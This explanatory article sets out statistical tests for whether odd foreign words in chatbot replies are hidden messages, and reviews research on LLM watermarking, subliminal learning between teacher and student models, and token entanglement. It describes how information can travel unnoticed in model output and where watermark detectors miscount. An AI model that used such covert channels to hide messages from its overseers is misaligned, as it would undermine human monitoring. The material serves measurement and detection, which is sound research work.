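Averaging probabilities per token can make a word that takes several tokens look more likely than it is. Suppose an Arabic word has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.9 and 0.95, and the English alternative is a single token with a probability of 0.2. The Arabic word's probability is the product of the three, about 0.017, so the English word is nearly 12 times as likely. But if the experimenter averages per token by taking the cube root of the product, the Arabic word gets 0.26 and appears more likely than the English one.

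A user can resample without special access by turning off the chatbot's memory, opening a new conversation and repeating the question. A word that never returns in 100 attempts probably has a rate below 3%. If its rate is one in a thousand, the user would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again. The original reply shouldn't count towards the rate, because somebody picked it out for containing the word. A word that keeps coming back can still be an artefact, though not one caused by an unlucky draw.

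The fifth test checks whether using the foreign word instead of its English equivalent changes the text that follows. The experimenter cuts the reply just after the word, makes a second copy with the English equivalent in its place, and has the model continue each copy many times. If the two sets of continuations are equally accurate and otherwise alike, the choice of word made no difference to the rest of the reply.

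A difference between the copies is harder to interpret. A foreign word can affect what follows without being a message, as when "salt et" makes "poivre" more likely. Accuracy can also drop because the edited text is unfamiliar to the model, as in the experiments on chains of thought. Lowe and colleagues similarly warn that an agent's network may fail when someone blanks out its incoming messages, even if those messages contained no information. A third copy, with a different foreign word of the same meaning, is a useful control. If nothing changes, the word could still be a message to an outside reader, because such a message needn't affect the rest of the reply.

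### A hidden yes or no

The sixth test is the first to address the definition of a message directly. The experimenter picks a candidate secret with two values, gives the model "yes" for some replies and "no" for others, and counts the odd word in each group. The information that the word carries about the secret is

I = H(p) − ½[H(p_yes) + H(p_no)]

where p_yes and p_no are the shares of replies containing the word in the two groups, and p is the share overall. H measures uncertainty in bits:

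H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the word is unrelated to the secret, I is 0. If it reveals the secret every time, I is 1 bit. Here are two constructed results, each with 100 replies for "yes" and 100 for "no":

| Replies with the word, "yes" | Replies with the word, "no" | H(p) | Average H within the groups | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 0.485 | 0.483 | about 0.002 bits |
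| 60 | 5 | 0.910 | 0.629 | about 0.28 bits |

The first result looks like luck. Even if the word had no connection with the secret, 200 replies would give about 0.004 bits on average, because two groups rarely match exactly. The experimenter can check this by shuffling the "yes" and "no" labels many times. With 12 and 9, nearly two shuffles in three produce a gap at least as large as the real one, while with 60 and 5 practically none do.

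So the second result needs an explanation, but it needn't be a code. Suppose the odd word is Latin, and the questions in the two groups were about different things:

| | Replies with Latin, "yes" | Replies with Latin, "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Legal questions | 60 of 72 | 5 of 6 |
| Other questions | 0 of 28 | 0 of 94 |
| All questions | 60 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

Five out of six replies to legal questions contained Latin, whatever the secret was, and replies to other questions never did. Within each topic, the word carries no information about the secret. The 0.28 bits arose because the "yes" group happened to contain 72 legal questions and the "no" group only six.

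Asking the model the same 100 questions under both values holds the topic fixed. The model version, settings and language should match too. In the goblin case, OpenAI held the task fixed when it compared training outputs with and without the word.

Testing many words for a link to a secret can also produce false positives. Someone who checks 200 words, and accepts any result that luck would produce only 5% of the time, should expect about ten false discoveries. A word that looks suspicious in the first batch of replies needs to be confirmed in a fresh batch.

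A negative result applies only to the secret the experimenter thought to test and the feature they counted. For example, if a sender put exactly one Arabic word in every reply and used the word's position as the code, an experimenter who counted replies with Arabic words would measure zero bits.

### What a receiver gains

In the seventh test, a person or a program reads new replies and guesses the secret. With the 60 and 5 result, a receiver who guesses "yes" whenever the word appears and "no" otherwise would be right 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With the 12 and 9 result, the receiver would be right 51.5% of the time.

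A coin toss isn't always the right comparison. In the Latin example, a receiver who ignored the Latin and guessed "yes" for every legal question would be right 83% of the time, and using the word would not improve that. The test should therefore give one receiver the original replies and another the same replies with the odd word translated, and let both see the questions. In a real case of this redundancy, Lowe and colleagues found that a program predicting an agent's next move did about as well without the agent's symbol, because the payoffs already provided as much information.

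Asking the chatbot what its odd word meant is a receiver test only if the experimenter knows the secret, has kept it out of the conversation, and checks the answers against it. If one receiver fails, that doesn't prove there was no message, because another receiver may have the right key or a better method.

### Inside the model

The last test is to look for internal activity that precedes the odd word, such as the rising signal for Chinese that *SASFT* found before unwanted Chinese words. Such activity can support an explanation that the output alone leaves open. But a researcher may find information inside a model that has no effect on what the model writes.

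*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) measured the two things separately, using prompts like the one about loving the number 23. The first measure was how well the eventual animal answer could be read from the model's internal state, averaged over its layers. For the second, Velmurugan ran prompts with two different numbers, copied the internal state from one run into the other partway through, and checked which prompt the final answer followed. A value of 1 would mean that the answer followed the copied state completely. The first measure was nearly the same in two Llama models, 0.259 in the smaller and 0.269 in the larger, but the second, taken halfway through the layers, was 0.04 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger.

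The eight tests can turn a vague suspicion into a claim about a particular secret and receiver that is specific enough for an experiment to disprove. Even together, they can't rule out every possible code in a reply, and researchers do study whether models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

### Watermarks

Engineers already put deliberate signals into the token choices of language models. A watermark lets software recognise text that a particular system wrote. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple one:

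1. Before each token, the software uses the previous token to start a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
2. It adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
3. It draws the next token in the usual way, so green tokens come up more often than they otherwise would.
4. Later, a detector with the same generator rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model.

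If T is the number of tokens, γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list and G the number of green tokens in the text, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 130 of the tokens are green. By chance, 100 would be expected, so z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. About one unmarked text in 75,000 would score this high. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the detection threshold at z = 4, which should give about three false positives in 100,000 unmarked texts, and *Signature filtering* (2026) still uses that threshold.

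A watermark meets every condition for an intended message, although it indicates only whether a system with this generator wrote the text. Readers see nothing unusual, because the signal is a surplus of green tokens spread over many ordinary words. No single token reveals it, since half of all tokens would be green even without a watermark. An Arabic word in an English recipe is nearly the opposite, because it is a single word that readers notice immediately.

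In tests on 200-token texts with δ = 2, the detector caught 98.4% of watermarked texts. Most of its failures were passages that the model had memorised and copied from human writing. A watermark has little effect on word choice where the wording is predictable. After "Barack", for example, the next word is almost certainly "Obama", whichever list it is on.

Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Google had built its SynthID-Text watermark into the Gemini chatbots earlier that year, and that researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million marked and unmarked replies. According to Nature Asia, one mode of the tool slightly lowers quality to make the mark stronger, while the other showed no loss of quality in that comparison. Google DeepMind (2024) says that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" for identifying machine-written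 content.

In principle, a green-list watermark could produce stray words as a side effect. In the earlier example, "and" has a probability of 0.97 and "et" 0.002. If "et" is green, "and" is red, and the remaining probability is split evenly between the lists, a δ of 2 raises the chance of "et" from 0.2% to about 1.3%. The signal would still be the overall surplus of green tokens, not the stray "et" itself. This is only a calculation, and no evidence links the Arabic words of April 2026 to a watermark.

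The detector can also mistake an artefact for a watermark. A repeated pair of tokens gets the same colour every time, so the repetitions aren't independent evidence. Suppose an unmarked text gets stuck in a loop, and 60 of its 200 tokens complete the same green pair. If half of the other 140 are green, the total is 130 and the detector flags the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair only once, which in this example lowers z to about 0.1.

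*A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the z-test wrongly flagged 56, 34 and 12 of 500 texts in three comparisons, each time more than the theory predicted. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also found the z-score imprecise and replaced it with an exact binomial calculation. That calculation is strictly valid only if the software decides each token's colour independently, rather than fixing the size of the green list.

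### Subliminal learning

Numbers can carry information about a model's hidden instructions although nobody designed them to. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal.
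2. They had the teacher continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They threw out any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tuned another copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on lists of numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves. The lists had been filtered and never mentioned an animal. The word "wolf" appeared in 8.9% of Qwen's answers before the training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. The highest rate came with the model's default opening instruction ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud…").

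The effect was fragile. The figure was 19.9% when an opening instruction called the same student ChatGPT, and 12.9% with no opening instruction. The effect also depended on the training method. LoRA, a common shortcut, leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The correction's "rank" sets how complex it can be. The wolf preference peaked at a rank of 32 and had almost disappeared at 512. Other animals peaked at other ranks, the effect never appeared for dolphins, and ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights removed it. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way of passing on a trait.

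A student that learns nothing might mean that the numbers contain nothing, or that this particular receiver can't use them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found evidence for the second explanation. Instead of training a student, they searched for the instruction that would make the teacher's numbers most probable. The average error of a candidate instruction s is

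L(s) = H + D(s* ‖ s)

where s* is the teacher's real instruction. H is the unavoidable randomness in the numbers, which is the same for every candidate. D measures how far the predictions under s differ from those under s*, and it is zero when the two instructions give identical predictions. With unlimited data, then, no instruction fits the numbers better than the real one, and under mild assumptions no other fits equally well.

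Nobody can try every possible instruction, so the researchers first adjusted a block of raw numbers in place of the instruction until it fitted the data, then asked the same model to put the block into words. They built up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that fitted best. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered text named the right animal. One text began by describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats". Text from seven other search methods never named the animal, and several of these methods produced gibberish that an unwary reader might have taken for a code.

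The method also recovered the animal from number lists that had taught the student nothing. Hu and colleagues then changed how they trained the students, for example by adjusting only the embeddings, the vectors that represent a model's input tokens. Some models that had shown no subliminal learning now did, so the lists had contained the information even when the first students failed to learn it.

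The teacher's numbers unintentionally carried information about its instruction. Nothing rewarded the teacher for revealing the instruction, but the instruction slightly shifted the probabilities of the numbers, and 10,000 samples were enough to expose the shift. A receiver usually has to be a copy of the same model, or close to one, because a different model's probabilities would respond differently to the instruction.

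### Token entanglement

Zur and colleagues proposed that particular tokens carry the effect. A model stores a list of only a few thousand numbers for each token, but its vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so these lists can't all be independent of one another. Some tokens therefore overlap, and raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. The researchers call such tokens entangled. On this account, an instruction to love owls makes the teacher write "087" a little more often. The student learns to favour "087", which also makes it more likely to write "owl".

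Several findings supported the idea. Telling a model to love an animal's entangled number increased its preference for that animal in 12 of 18 cases, compared with 7 of 18 for subliminal learning. The two methods often worked for the same animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more frequent in that animal's training lists than in the others. But when the researchers kept the teacher from using any token with a probability below 5%, GPT-4.1 nano's learned preference for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. If entangled tokens are mostly improbable, they can explain only part of the effect.

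*Was it owl a dream*, an informal post based on one night's work with a small Llama model, raises the problem of selection. It examined 50 pairs of animals and numbers. When the instruction favoured an animal, that animal's score rose clearly through the model's layers, but the paired number's score stayed almost flat. For peacocks, the instruction raised the scores of all the most affected numbers by about the same amount. For octopuses, even the most "entangled" number's score fell slightly. If numbers are picked because their scores rose most, their large increases don't show that they have any special tie to the animal. The post describes its results as inconclusive.

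A remark accompanying the post suggests a simpler reason for the best-known pair, owls and "087": the number resembles "OWL" written in digits, as people sometimes do online. That might explain this pair, but it doesn't explain cats and 23.

Velmurugan tested the geometric part of the idea on 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. If overlapping directions are responsible, the overlap between an animal and a number should predict how much the number affects the choice of that animal. The correlation was weak, at 0.19 in the smaller Llama model and 0.11 in the larger one.

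Two small Qwen models split a number such as 087 into separate digits. When Velmurugan averaged the scores per token and pooled numbers of one, two and three digits, animals and numbers appeared to be positively linked, with correlations of 0.10 and 0.23. The correlations fell to −0.05 and −0.03 when the comparison allowed for the number of digits. The apparent link came from the length of the numbers, just as the link between Latin and the secret came from legal questions.

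These tests prompted a model whose weights were fixed, so they don't directly show how a student acquires a preference during training. Velmurugan cites other work which argues that a student can acquire one without entanglement, and which attributes the effect to the few positions in the lists where differently instructed teachers would write different digits. Nief and colleagues note that hiding those positions from the student eliminated the effect. No one has yet explained why learning to match a few digits should change a model's favourite animal.
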